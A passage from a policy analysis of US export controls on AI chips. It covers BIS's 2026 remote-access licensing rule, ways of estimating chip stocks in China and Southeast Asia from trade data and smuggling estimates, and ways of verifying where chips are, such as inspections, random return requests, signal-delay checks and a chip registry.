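The exclusion for commercial recommender systems spares many ordinary Chinese businesses. For example, an online retailer selling to customers in Indonesia has good reason to run its recommender system on chips near those customers, because the system responds faster there.

But an operator can't easily check what a customer does with its chips. Suppose a Chinese social media company rents 3,000 H100s and tells the operator that 2,400 of them are for recommendations. The other 600 add up to 9.5 million TPP, so the operator would conclude that it doesn't need a license. If the company actually used only 2,000 for recommendations, the remaining 1,000 would put the operator well over the licensing threshold.

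An operator could ask for a written statement of use or give the recommender system its own set of machines. Neither would prove much without a way to see what the machines were doing, and cloud companies usually promise customers not to look. Power use and network traffic might give clues, but recommender systems increasingly use the same kinds of neural networks as language models, so the two may be hard to tell apart from outside.

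This exclusion would also distort any count based on the applications. A data center with 5,000 H100s running recommendations for Chinese companies might file nothing, while one with 800 running a chatbot would have to apply. If everyone described their use honestly, adding up the licenses would give the computing power that BIS considers risky, not the total that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The 90-day provision

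Some data centers were already above the threshold on November 19, 2026. BIS gave them 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The deadline is February 17, 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). A separate provision let some shipments already on their way on November 19 continue for about 30 days.

The operator must have a license by the deadline, and applying in time isn't enough. That could be a problem if dozens of operators apply at the same time, since BIS was already struggling with a backlog in 2025. The phrase "future export restrictions" is also vague. It could mean that BIS would block the operator's next delivery of chips, or that it would add the operator to the Entity List, which BIS mentions elsewhere in the rule as a possible response to evasion.

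BIS may have chosen to threaten operators' future chip supplies because its authority over existing arrangements is open to dispute. Operators had relied for years on BIS's opinion that they could rent out computing power without a license. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese customers. An operator that disagrees with BIS might win in court but still be unable to buy more Nvidia chips.

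For counting purposes, the 90-day provision could be the most valuable part of the rule. If operators comply, BIS will receive applications by mid-February covering many of the largest existing rentals to Chinese companies, a list it has never had before. Like the remote-user lists from H200 exporters, however, it will cover only one point in time unless BIS makes regular updates a condition of each license.

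### Reports from the five countries

The other large change in November was a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It applies to advanced chips going to or changing hands within these countries, whatever the customer plans to use them for. A Brazilian hospital buying a single H100 server for its own research would need a license, unless another exception applied. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

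Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, as are subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is American, provided someone files a report. Microsoft could add 10,000 chips to a Malaysian data center without waiting for BIS approval, while a Malaysian competitor ordering the same chips would have to apply for a license. If Microsoft then rented chips totaling more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, it would need a license, because that requirement applies regardless of who owns the data center.

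According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor has to file the report. This requirement could fill the gap left by US export declarations, because a server maker in Taiwan that ships directly to an American cloud company in Malaysia is a reexporter and would have to report.

How much BIS learns will depend on what the report contains. BIS's summary of the rule mentions only "certain reporting requirements" and doesn't specify the report's contents or due date. Neither can reliably be inferred from existing BIS reports, which vary widely in content and frequency.

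The contents of the reports matter a great deal here because American cloud companies own much of the computing power in these countries. A report with the model, quantity, serial numbers and site address would let BIS build a reasonable record of new deliveries. A report with only the buyer's name and the value of the order would add little to what BIS could learn from a company's financial statements. Either way, the exporter can report only what it delivered. It has no particular reason to know whether the American company switched the chips on, moved them or rented them to a user in Shanghai.

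For local companies, BIS will receive license applications instead of reports. The applications give only planned quantities, so BIS can't add them to the quantities reported for American companies to get Malaysia's total.

### Would the burden be worth it?

Operators have reason to complain about the work this reporting takes. A cloud company now has to find out where each large customer has its headquarters, who ultimately owns it, whether it is buying for someone else, and in some cases what it runs on the chips. The company also has to keep a running TPP total and update it whenever a customer rents more machines. Even governments can find it hard to establish who owns a company, as the long argument over Megaspeed's owners shows.

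These checks are more reasonable for a large customer than for a small one. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each H100, a customer renting 757 of them would pay about $13 million a year. An operator signing a contract of that size would normally want to know who will pay the bill, and looking up the parent company adds little to the cost. The burden becomes much heavier if BIS applies the threshold to the total number of chips rented by all Chinese customers on a linked network, because a large cloud company would then have to investigate thousands of customers who each rent a chip or two.

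The rule may cost companies more in lost business than in paperwork. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The figure doesn't measure needless harm, because delayed contracts may still go ahead and some of the contracts are presumably rentals that BIS wanted to stop. It does suggest that operators are taking the rule seriously. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese laboratories may move their training back to China and keep running finished models abroad. If that happens, BIS will learn less and less from the data center applications about how Chinese developers train their models.

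A harder objection to answer is that adding up linked sites puts BIS's strictest requirement on large cloud companies that run their data centers as one network and keep good records, while four unconnected small operators can serve the same customer without filing anything. The rule also gives operators a reason to disconnect sites that would work better together.

To close this gap, BIS would have to add up computing power by customer instead of by data center. Every operator would report the name of each Chinese customer renting more than a modest amount of computing power, the number and type of chips it rented, and the dates. If BIS set the threshold at 1 million TPP, or about 63 H100s, a company renting 700 chips from each of four operators would appear in four reports, and an official could see that it had 2,800 chips in total. Operators would not need to report a start-up renting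 a single server.

Customers would object to this more strongly than to anything in the November rule. A list of rentals can reveal that a company is about to train a new model, roughly how large the model will be, and when it might be ready. The US government would hold this information about companies that compete with American ones. Customers with no Chinese connection could be affected too, because an operator has to check who they are before it can leave them out. Some customers would move to a provider whose chips are beyond the reach of US law.

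In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report when a customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It hadn't finalized the proposal when the Biden administration ended a year later.

A report limited to names, quantities and dates would be a fair compromise for large rentals. Banks already report large cash transactions to the US government without explaining what the customer plans to buy, and a data center could file similar reports without inspecting a customer's code or data. These reports would not help with the recommender exclusion, which depends on information they would leave out. BIS could drop the exclusion for reporting but keep it for licensing, so that operators would report every large rental to a Chinese company but need permission only for some.

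## From filings to an estimate of chips in use

No filing gives the number of AI chips running in Malaysia or China today. An analyst who wants that number has to work it out the way a warehouse keeps its books:

chips now = chips at the start + arrivals − departures − retirements + net unreported chips

Net unreported chips are the chips that entered a country without a record, minus those that left without one. This number is probably large and positive for China, but it may be negative for Malaysia, since a chip smuggled from Johor to Shenzhen usually appears in Malaysia's import records but not in its export records.

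### Where the numbers come from

The opening count has limited importance because most of the world's AI chips are new. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware at $11.3 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 and at $111 billion for the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a perfect count from a year ago would cover less than 40 percent of current capacity.

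Filings are most informative about arrivals, but license files are a poor guide even for these. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the January 2026 policy on the H200 could permit exports of up to one million chips to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. An analyst who used the ceiling as an estimate of shipments would have overstated them by a factor of about 25.

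Export declarations are a better starting point, but Avellar and Grunewald note that the government doesn't publish them, so outside analysts have to start from company sales or published trade statistics.

An analyst can estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing its revenue by the average price per chip. Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by model, so Epoch AI infers the mix from what the company tells investors. The result depends heavily on the assumed average price. At $30,000 per chip, $111 billion in revenue is 3.7 million chips, and at $40,000 it is 2.8 million. In *AI chip sales*, Epoch is still more confident in its estimates for Nvidia than for any other designer, and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips, for which it has mostly indirect evidence.

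Sales figures are much worse at showing where the chips went. Nvidia has sorted its revenue by the customer's billing address. In fiscal 2025, it attributed 18 percent of revenue to Singapore but said that less than 2 percent came from products shipped there.

Data center inventories avoid most of these problems. They can replace the whole calculation for the few sites that submit them, as long as the analyst subtracts those sites' chips from the import figures.

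Hardly anyone reports retiring chips. Meta's paper on Llama 3 gives a rough idea of how often they fail. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors interrupted the work 148 times and faulty chip memory another 72. If that rate continued and Meta scrapped every faulty chip, it would lose about 9 percent of those chips a year. The true figure is presumably lower, since a restart or a repair fixes some faults. Owners also replace working chips with better ones, and they may sell the old ones, perhaps abroad, instead of scrapping them.

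It can be just as hard to establish how many chips have left a country. Malaysia's export permits cover only companies that apply for them, and the Megaspeed case shows how many chips could leave unreported. According to Grunewald, Nvidia's audit in late 2025 found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, so this company's unreported departures could be close to zero or close to 50,000.

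### What customs records can show

Most countries classify imports and exports by the Harmonized System, a shared list of product codes that doesn't mention AI chips. The same accelerator can be recorded as an integrated circuit at one border, as a computer part at the next once it is mounted on a circuit board, and as part of a server at a third. Servers fall under heading 8471, which also covers laptops. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion in March 2025. AI servers are the most likely explanation for a jump of that size, but the product code is too broad to confirm it.

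Analysts therefore look at the price per machine. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculate that the computers China imports from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells supply-chain data, but this part of their argument uses public statistics.

An average price of $400,000 per machine isn't enough to identify the model. A shipment of nine machines worth $3.6 million could be nine eight-chip servers at $400,000 each. It could also be one 72-chip rack at an assumed $3.5 million and eight servers without AI chips at $12,500 each. Both shipments contain 72 AI chips because the price per chip is about $50,000 in each case, so total value is a safer basis for counting chips than the number of machines.

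Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can reveal unreported chips. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $50,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 64,000 chips if it consisted entirely of AI servers. The Chinese figure is informative because selling these chips inside China is not illegal, as Epoch AI notes, so a smuggler who misleads Malaysian customs may still declare the goods fairly honestly on arrival.

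A gap like this doesn't prove smuggling, because countries often leave goods in transit out of their export statistics and don't all define a trading partner the same way. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it is going, so a server made in Taiwan and sent through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. Some of these servers contain no AI chips and were exported legally.

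The other danger is counting the same chips more than once. Suppose 8,000 H100s leave Taiwan on circuit boards for a factory in Mexico, which builds them into 1,000 servers. The servers go to a distributor in Texas and then to a data center in Malaysia, which sends 250 of them on to China. Adding up each country's imports would count these 8,000 chips as 26,000: 8,000 each for Mexico, the United States and Malaysia, and 2,000 for China.

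Subtracting departures fixes this. Mexico and the United States end up with none, Malaysia with 6,000 and China with 2,000. But if the Malaysian company hides the last shipment, the books will show 8,000 chips in Malaysia. An investigator who then adds the 2,000 smuggled chips to China's total will count 10,000 chips when only 8,000 exist. Anyone who adds an estimate of smuggled chips to China's total should therefore subtract the same number from another country's total.

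In January 2026 President Trump put a 25 percent tariff on some AI chips and defined them by performance, which ordinary customs codes don't do. The definition covers two narrow ranges. The first includes the H200 and covers chips with a TPP of roughly 14,000 to 17,500 and a DRAM bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second includes AMD's MI325X. Both ranges exclude the H100, because its bandwidth is too low, and the B200, because its bandwidth is too high.

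The tariff improves the data for these two models. It exempts chips for American data centers and several other domestic uses, so the chips it taxes should mostly be those passing through an American laboratory on the way to China. Officials can compare the number of taxed chips with the export declarations. But Taiwan and Malaysia haven't changed their own codes, and the tariff provides no data on chips that never enter the United States, which are the hardest to count.

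### A worked example

Suppose a country has a growing data center industry and some smuggling. Its customs agency recorded $5 billion of imports last year under the code for servers. An analyst thinks AI servers made up $3.5 billion to $4.4 billion of this and cost $40,000 to $50,000 per chip. The low estimate is $3.5 billion divided by $50,000, or 70,000 chips, and the high estimate is $4.4 billion divided by $40,000, or 110,000 chips.

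The analyst is 90 percent confident in each range below.

| Term | Range | Middle | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at the start | 60,000 to 80,000 | 70,000 | last year's estimate |
| Arrivals | 70,000 to 110,000 | 90,000 | customs value and price |
| Recorded departures | 4,000 to 6,000 | 5,000 | export permits |
| Retirements | 2,000 to 6,000 | 4,000 | assumed failure rate |
| Net unreported | −30,000 to +2,000 | −14,000 | investigations and guesswork |
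| Chips now | 109,000 to 165,000 | 137,000 | |

If every error pointed the same way, the answer could be as low as 88,000 or as high as 186,000. Independent errors are unlikely to line up like this, because some of them will cancel. The usual method is to square half the width of each range, add the squares and take the square root of the sum. Here that gives about 28,000 on either side of 137,000.

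Arrivals cause the most uncertainty, because the analyst had to guess both the price and the share of AI servers. If BIS received good delivery reports and could state arrivals to within 2,000 chips, the final range would narrow to between 118,000 and 156,000. Net unreported chips would then account for about 70 percent of the remaining uncertainty, measured by squared margins of error. Even if officials knew every other number exactly, the total would still be uncertain by 16,000 chips in either direction. More paperwork from honest exporters would barely reduce that uncertainty, so officials would have to inspect sites in person.

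The result also counts chips that aren't running. If 5 to 15 percent are in boxes or waiting for electricity, the number in use is another 7,000 to 21,000 lower. Checking totals against power capacity can show when they are much too high. Grunewald reports that the Bangkok company OBON received about $2.5 billion of servers, which would have needed over 100 megawatts in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data centers. But smaller disagreements can't be settled by looking at electricity use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

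### One million H20s

A total of 137,000 chips could mean new Blackwells or A100s from 2020, so analysts usually convert their counts into "H100 equivalents". The result depends on which property of the chip they compare.

With total processing performance, one million H20s come to:

1,000,000 × 2,368 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 150,000 H100 equivalents

With memory bandwidth, they come to:

1,000,000 × 4,000 ÷ 3,350 ≈ 1,194,000 H100 equivalents

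The same chips count for eight times as much in the second calculation, and the difference matters for policy. In the spring of 2025, IFP put the number of H20s in China at roughly a million, called them 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference (running a finished model), and argued for adding memory bandwidth to the export limits. That advantage holds when a chip serves one user at a time. In the earlier example with 200 simultaneous users, an H20 produced only 22 percent as much text as an H100, so a million H20s would be equivalent to about 220,000 H100s.

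Most published totals compare chips by processing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts 1,495,352 H20s into 223,658 H100 equivalents by comparing 8-bit operations per second. Comparing memory bandwidth instead would give 1.79 million. Making this change for the H20s alone would raise ChinaTalk's total for China from about 2.7 million to about 4.3 million H100 equivalents.

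Different measures of processing power can give different H100-equivalent counts for the same chips. Epoch AI's method, which compares 8-bit speeds, counts 100,000 of the processors in Nvidia's GB300 system as about 253,000 H100 equivalents. Total processing performance (TPP), which uses the processors' higher 4-bit score, gives 379,000.

In November 2026 Epoch introduced an Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A government that wants to know how many AI agents a rival can run should probably use an index like this and reserve TPP for estimating training capacity. It should at least keep the original counts of each chip model, since nobody can recover them from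 a total in H100 equivalents.

### How many chips reached China illegally?

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its central figure is 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

Epoch estimated the same quantity in two ways. It first listed the alleged cases of diversion, mainly from indictments and news investigations, and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. It then lowered this total to account for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a central figure of 530,000.

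The estimate of smuggled chips depends heavily on the correction for undetected smuggling. Epoch assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of diverted computing power has been detected (a footnote has 10 to 60 percent), with a central guess of about 25 percent. It bases this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at a rate of 10 percent.

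The list also depends heavily on two cases, the alleged Super Micro scheme and Megaspeed, which account for nearly 90 percent of its computing power. If Nvidia has in fact found nearly all of Megaspeed's chips, the list's total falls from 282,000 H100 equivalents to about 171,000. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, most of them selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year each. It then added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The central estimate was 700,000 H100 equivalents, with an even wider range than the first method gave.

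Other researchers have reached broadly similar estimates. Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined.

| Estimate of smuggling into China | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
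| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed much of its gray-market model from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, all three estimates will include some of that error. Epoch's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch thinks smugglers moved more Blackwells.

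The units are easy to confuse here too. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Epoch's own count of physical chips for those years is 466,000, so the estimate does not conflict with Epoch's figure of 660,000 H100 equivalents.

Trade records provide a more independent check. The Malaysian gap of about 64,000 chips would be 14 percent of Epoch's estimate of 466,000, which is plausible for one route. Searches of public records for individual shipments find far less: C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. The servers in the Super Micro case alone were allegedly worth almost 190 times as much. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

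Smuggling may have grown since then. Nanos and colleagues estimate that at least $11 billion of servers, most of them apparently with AI chips, reached China through Southeast Asia in 2026. At $50,000 per chip, that would be up to 220,000 chips. They also say that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and the rest of the server, that would be more than a million H100s. Their firm keeps much of the evidence for this larger claim private, so the claim deserves less weight than Epoch's estimate, which outsiders can check. The two could both be right, since the larger claim covers almost another year.

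### China's total, and everyone else's

Adding legal imports and domestic production brings the total in China to around 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, based on Epoch's shares. ChinaTalk's 2.7 million is higher partly because it includes Western cloud computing that Chinese companies rent. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power, so a count of lawful imports and Huawei's output would miss that share.

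ChinaTalk also tried to check its figure of 2.7 million by estimating how much computing power China's AI services need. The result was suspiciously close, at 2.8 million H100 equivalents. The second analyst was a colleague of the first, published a day later and admitted to a good deal of guesswork, so the match shows little more than that 2.7 million is a reasonable number.

China's production of AI chips remains small by world standards. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory.

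For the rest of the world, Epoch AI's best evidence comes from customs records. Its explorer of AI chip imports, released in October 2026, combines them with data on domestic production. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the whole of Europe, so an error that would be trivial in the American total could double or halve a small country's total.

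Each country's share of AI chips doesn't show who controls them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and some of it is in data centers abroad. Ownership figures also don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they train and run their models on.

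### Official figures

Little official data exists to compare with these estimates. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its November 2026 rule on remote access without saying how many chips Chinese companies rent. The Federal Reserve (2026) has published a chart of AI computing power by country, but its staff used Epoch's data, so the chart can't be used to check Epoch's estimates. The staff treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

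US officials have occasionally given figures. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. His figure was for production capacity, which is only one part of China's arrivals.

China's industry ministry put the country's total "intelligent computing power" at 788 exaflops in mid-2025, or 788 million trillion operations per second. If that refers to 16-bit operations, as is common in Chinese statistics, it equals about 800,000 H100s. Epoch's total for the end of that year is more than twice as high. Six months of purchases would explain some of the difference, and companies with smuggled chips have a reason to leave them out of a government survey.

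## Checking whether reported chips are where they should be

Suppose an exporter truthfully declares that it shipped 1,000 H100s to a data center in Johor. Over the next year, the owner sells 200 of the chips to a company in Penang, and a lender seizes another 100. The owner also returns 30 faulty chips to the maker and gets replacements with new serial numbers. The US record still lists 1,000 chips in Johor, but the site has only 700, and 30 of those have serial numbers the exporter never saw.

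Nobody in this example smuggled anything, but the records would look much the same if 300 chips had gone to Shenzhen. Some delivery addresses are also a poor guide to the chips' location from the start, because they belong to a distributor, a warehouse or a server factory. To find out where the chips are now, someone has to check the chips themselves, or at least evidence that is harder to fake than an invoice.

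### The main methods

Avellar and Grunewald compare six ways of checking a chip's location that they think BIS could put in place within about a year. The ratings below are their judgments, not measured success rates.

| Method | What happens | Access needed | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | an auditor follows a sample of chips through the paperwork | not invasive | relatively established | low |
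| On-site inspection | inspectors visit and check serial numbers | invasive | established | high |
| Remote video | inspectors watch through fixed cameras | relatively invasive, for setup only | relatively established | medium |
| Video walkthrough | staff carry a camera where the auditor tells them | relatively invasive | relatively established | medium |
| Random return request | the owner sends in particular chips at short notice | relatively invasive | novel | high |
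| Signal delay | a server times the chip's reply to a message | not invasive | novel | high |

The "high" ratings for return requests and signal delay deserve some caution, because no export control agency has yet used either method. On-site inspections have the same rating but also a long record of use.

In document tracing, an auditor compares the license, export declaration, purchase order and invoice, then checks them against freight papers, tracking data and the warehouse's receipts. This can catch an American company that sells directly to a banned customer. It is much weaker against a careful smuggler, who can forge a receipt or sell through several shell companies. Much of the reading is routine, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest BIS could use language models for it.

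Inspectors on site can count the chips, but they need to know how many to expect. BIS doesn't routinely collect serial numbers for AI chips, so inspectors may have to get them from the manufacturer or from the company they are inspecting. Even without serial numbers, an inspector can tell that something is wrong if customs records show 50,000 chips going to a building with room for 5,000.

An inspector who only checks serial numbers against a list can also be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and deceived inspectors with non-working replica servers. Prosecutors say the replicas had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and that the real machines had already left for China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend looking for tampered labels and checking that the equipment works.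 The strongest test is to have a running chip prove its identity with its built-in secret cryptographic key, which can't be faked with a sticker.

Inspecting by video saves the cost of travel, but the company under inspection controls the room, and AI can now generate convincing fake footage in real time. Each fixed camera should be in view of another, so that anyone tampering with one is recorded. During a video walkthrough, the auditor can ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. These precautions make faking harder, but a replica server would look as convincing on video as in person, and a remote auditor can't touch it.

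### Asking for a few chips back

In a random return request, BIS would choose serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would examine them and send them back.

The method depends on sampling. Suppose a data center should have 5,000 chips and 10 percent are missing. If BIS asks for 30 at random, the chance of hitting at least one missing chip is:

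1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent

If only 1 percent are missing, the chance of finding a missing chip falls to 26 percent, and BIS would have to ask about some 300 chips to raise it back to 95 percent. The same arithmetic applies to an inspector who checks a sample of serial numbers. Sampling is therefore likely to reveal the loss of a whole row of servers, but it is likely to miss 50 chips carried out in suitcases.

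Avellar and Grunewald don't expect returns to be much of a burden, because data centers already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. That is far below the 9 percent upper limit implied by Meta's failure figures. Still, removing one chip from an eight-chip server can put the other seven out of use for a while, so BIS might need to lend a replacement.

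A smuggler could also sometimes meet the deadline by flying a chip back, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Requiring a known courier to collect the chip from the data center would make this harder. It would be harder still if BIS asked for 30 chips at once, since all of them would have to get through customs in two countries.

### How signal delay limits distance

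For a delay check, a "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. In ordinary optical fiber, a signal covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Light in empty space covers about 300, and some radio links come close to that, so a cautious inspector would use the higher figure.

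| Round-trip time | Maximum distance in ordinary fiber | Maximum distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | 3,900 km |

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so even at the speed of light a signal needs about 17 milliseconds to get there and back. If a chip responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can't be in Shenzhen.

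The chip could be almost anywhere within 750 kilometers of Singapore, an area that includes Johor, Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra. The true distance is usually well below the maximum, because bends in the cables, network equipment and the time the chip takes to sign its reply all add delay that the formula leaves out. A second landmark in Kuala Lumpur would give another circle, and the chip would have to be where the two overlap. More landmarks can shrink the overlap, but not to a single building, so the reading would hardly change if the owner sold the chip to a company across town.

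This is a bigger problem near China's border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so even a chip that replied to a landmark in Hanoi within 2 milliseconds could still be in China.

An owner can cheat by delaying the chip's reply. This can't make the chip seem closer, but a reply after 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in China or from a correctly located chip with a poor connection. If BIS set a generous limit, such as 30 milliseconds, to avoid false alarms, a smuggler with a direct private fiber line from Shenzhen to Singapore could reply in 27 milliseconds and pass. A limit below 17 milliseconds would be safer, but landmarks would have to be close enough for correctly located chips to meet it.

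Stealing the chip's key is a more serious attack. Normally, a computer in Johor can't answer quickly enough for a chip in Shenzhen, because it has to forward the random number there and wait for the signature. With a copy of the key, it could sign the number itself and answer immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies protecting this key as the main security problem for such location checks. The paper considers governments trying to evade a treaty, and they could spend far more on extracting a key than an ordinary smuggler. An attacker could also take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements.

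Signal delay can be measured only when a chip is powered on and online. If a shipment leaves Taiwan in January and the data center has no electricity until July, BIS gets no readings for six months. It also gets none from a chip in China that its owner never connects to the internet. A rule could set a date by which every chip must check in, but BIS would need a list of chips to know which ones were late. Signal delay also can't show who is renting a chip.

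Location verification is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the software would cost under $1 million and that the landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The high figure is the price of 250 chips at $50,000 each. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. However, Nvidia's software is opt-in, so smugglers are unlikely to use it.

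### What a chip registry would add

Avellar and Grunewald also propose a central BIS registry of chip serial numbers and owners. It would give inspectors a list to check and let BIS choose chips for return requests. A useful registry would be somewhat like a country's vehicle register, with an entry for each chip from its first sale until it is destroyed.

Each chip would need an identity that is hard to copy, ideally its serial number linked to its cryptographic key. When a chip was sold, the seller and the buyer would both report the transfer. When it failed, the owner would report the failure, with evidence such as a receipt from the manufacturer or recycler. BIS would regularly compare these reports with inspections, location checks and new deliveries.

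Suppose a Johor operator with 1,000 registered chips receives 100 more, sells 200 to a company in Penang and scraps 20. The registry should then show 880. If inspectors find only 850, they know which 30 are missing. If the Penang company confirms receiving only 190, BIS has another 10 to ask about. With today's records, BIS might know only that exporters had sent the operator 1,100 chips.

| Event | Reports by shipment | Chip registry |
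|---|---|---|
| Delivery | quantity and recipient, if someone has to file | the identity of each chip |
| Local resale | often no filing | a report from each party |
| Replacement under warranty | old chip stays on the books | old identity closed, new one opened |
| Scrapping | usually no filing | chip removed, with evidence |
| Travel through several countries | risk of counting the chip several times | one chip, one current location |

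Scrapping would need the most supervision, because an operator could claim to have scrapped a chip that is now in China. The supercomputing center's replacement rate could serve as a rough benchmark. An operator with 1,000 similar chips would expect to replace four or five a year, so one that reported scrapping 100 would deserve a visit. If a chip reported as scrapped later responded to a landmark server or came in for repair, BIS would know that the report was false.

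Parts of such a registry already exist. Approved data centers keep inventories for BIS, and Gigabyte used its sales records to match the rack in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer. Storing a few million more entries is easy, but getting foreign owners to update them is much harder, particularly because a chip works just as well after its registration lapses. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that covering reexports would take cooperation from resellers and foreign governments, which BIS may not get everywhere. The manufacturer could help by refusing repairs and software updates for unregistered chips, but that would also punish people who bought secondhand chips in good faith.

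### Who would do the checking

BIS is small for this job. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, which has to cover licensing and enforcement for everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. The Trump administration requested $450 million for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that amount wouldn't fully match BIS's resources to its duties.

Few BIS staff work in the countries where the chips are. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security reported that one BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS carried out roughly 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal 2023, for all kinds of goods. An officer who visited two data centers every week would complete about 100 visits a year and have no time for other work.

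Avellar and Grunewald therefore want private auditors, accredited by BIS, to do much of the checking. No such accreditation system exists yet. Letting exporters choose and pay their own auditors would also create a conflict of interest, since an auditor who found too many missing chips might lose customers. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors itself.

BIS could sensibly reserve expensive visits for suspicious cases. It could run delay checks continuously, ask for a video walkthrough when a chip responded too slowly or not at all, and send inspectors if the video didn't resolve the suspicion. This still depends on BIS knowing which chips to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar problem in Iraq, where its early inspections concentrated on declared sites and missed a secret nuclear weapons program.

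### The Chip Security Act

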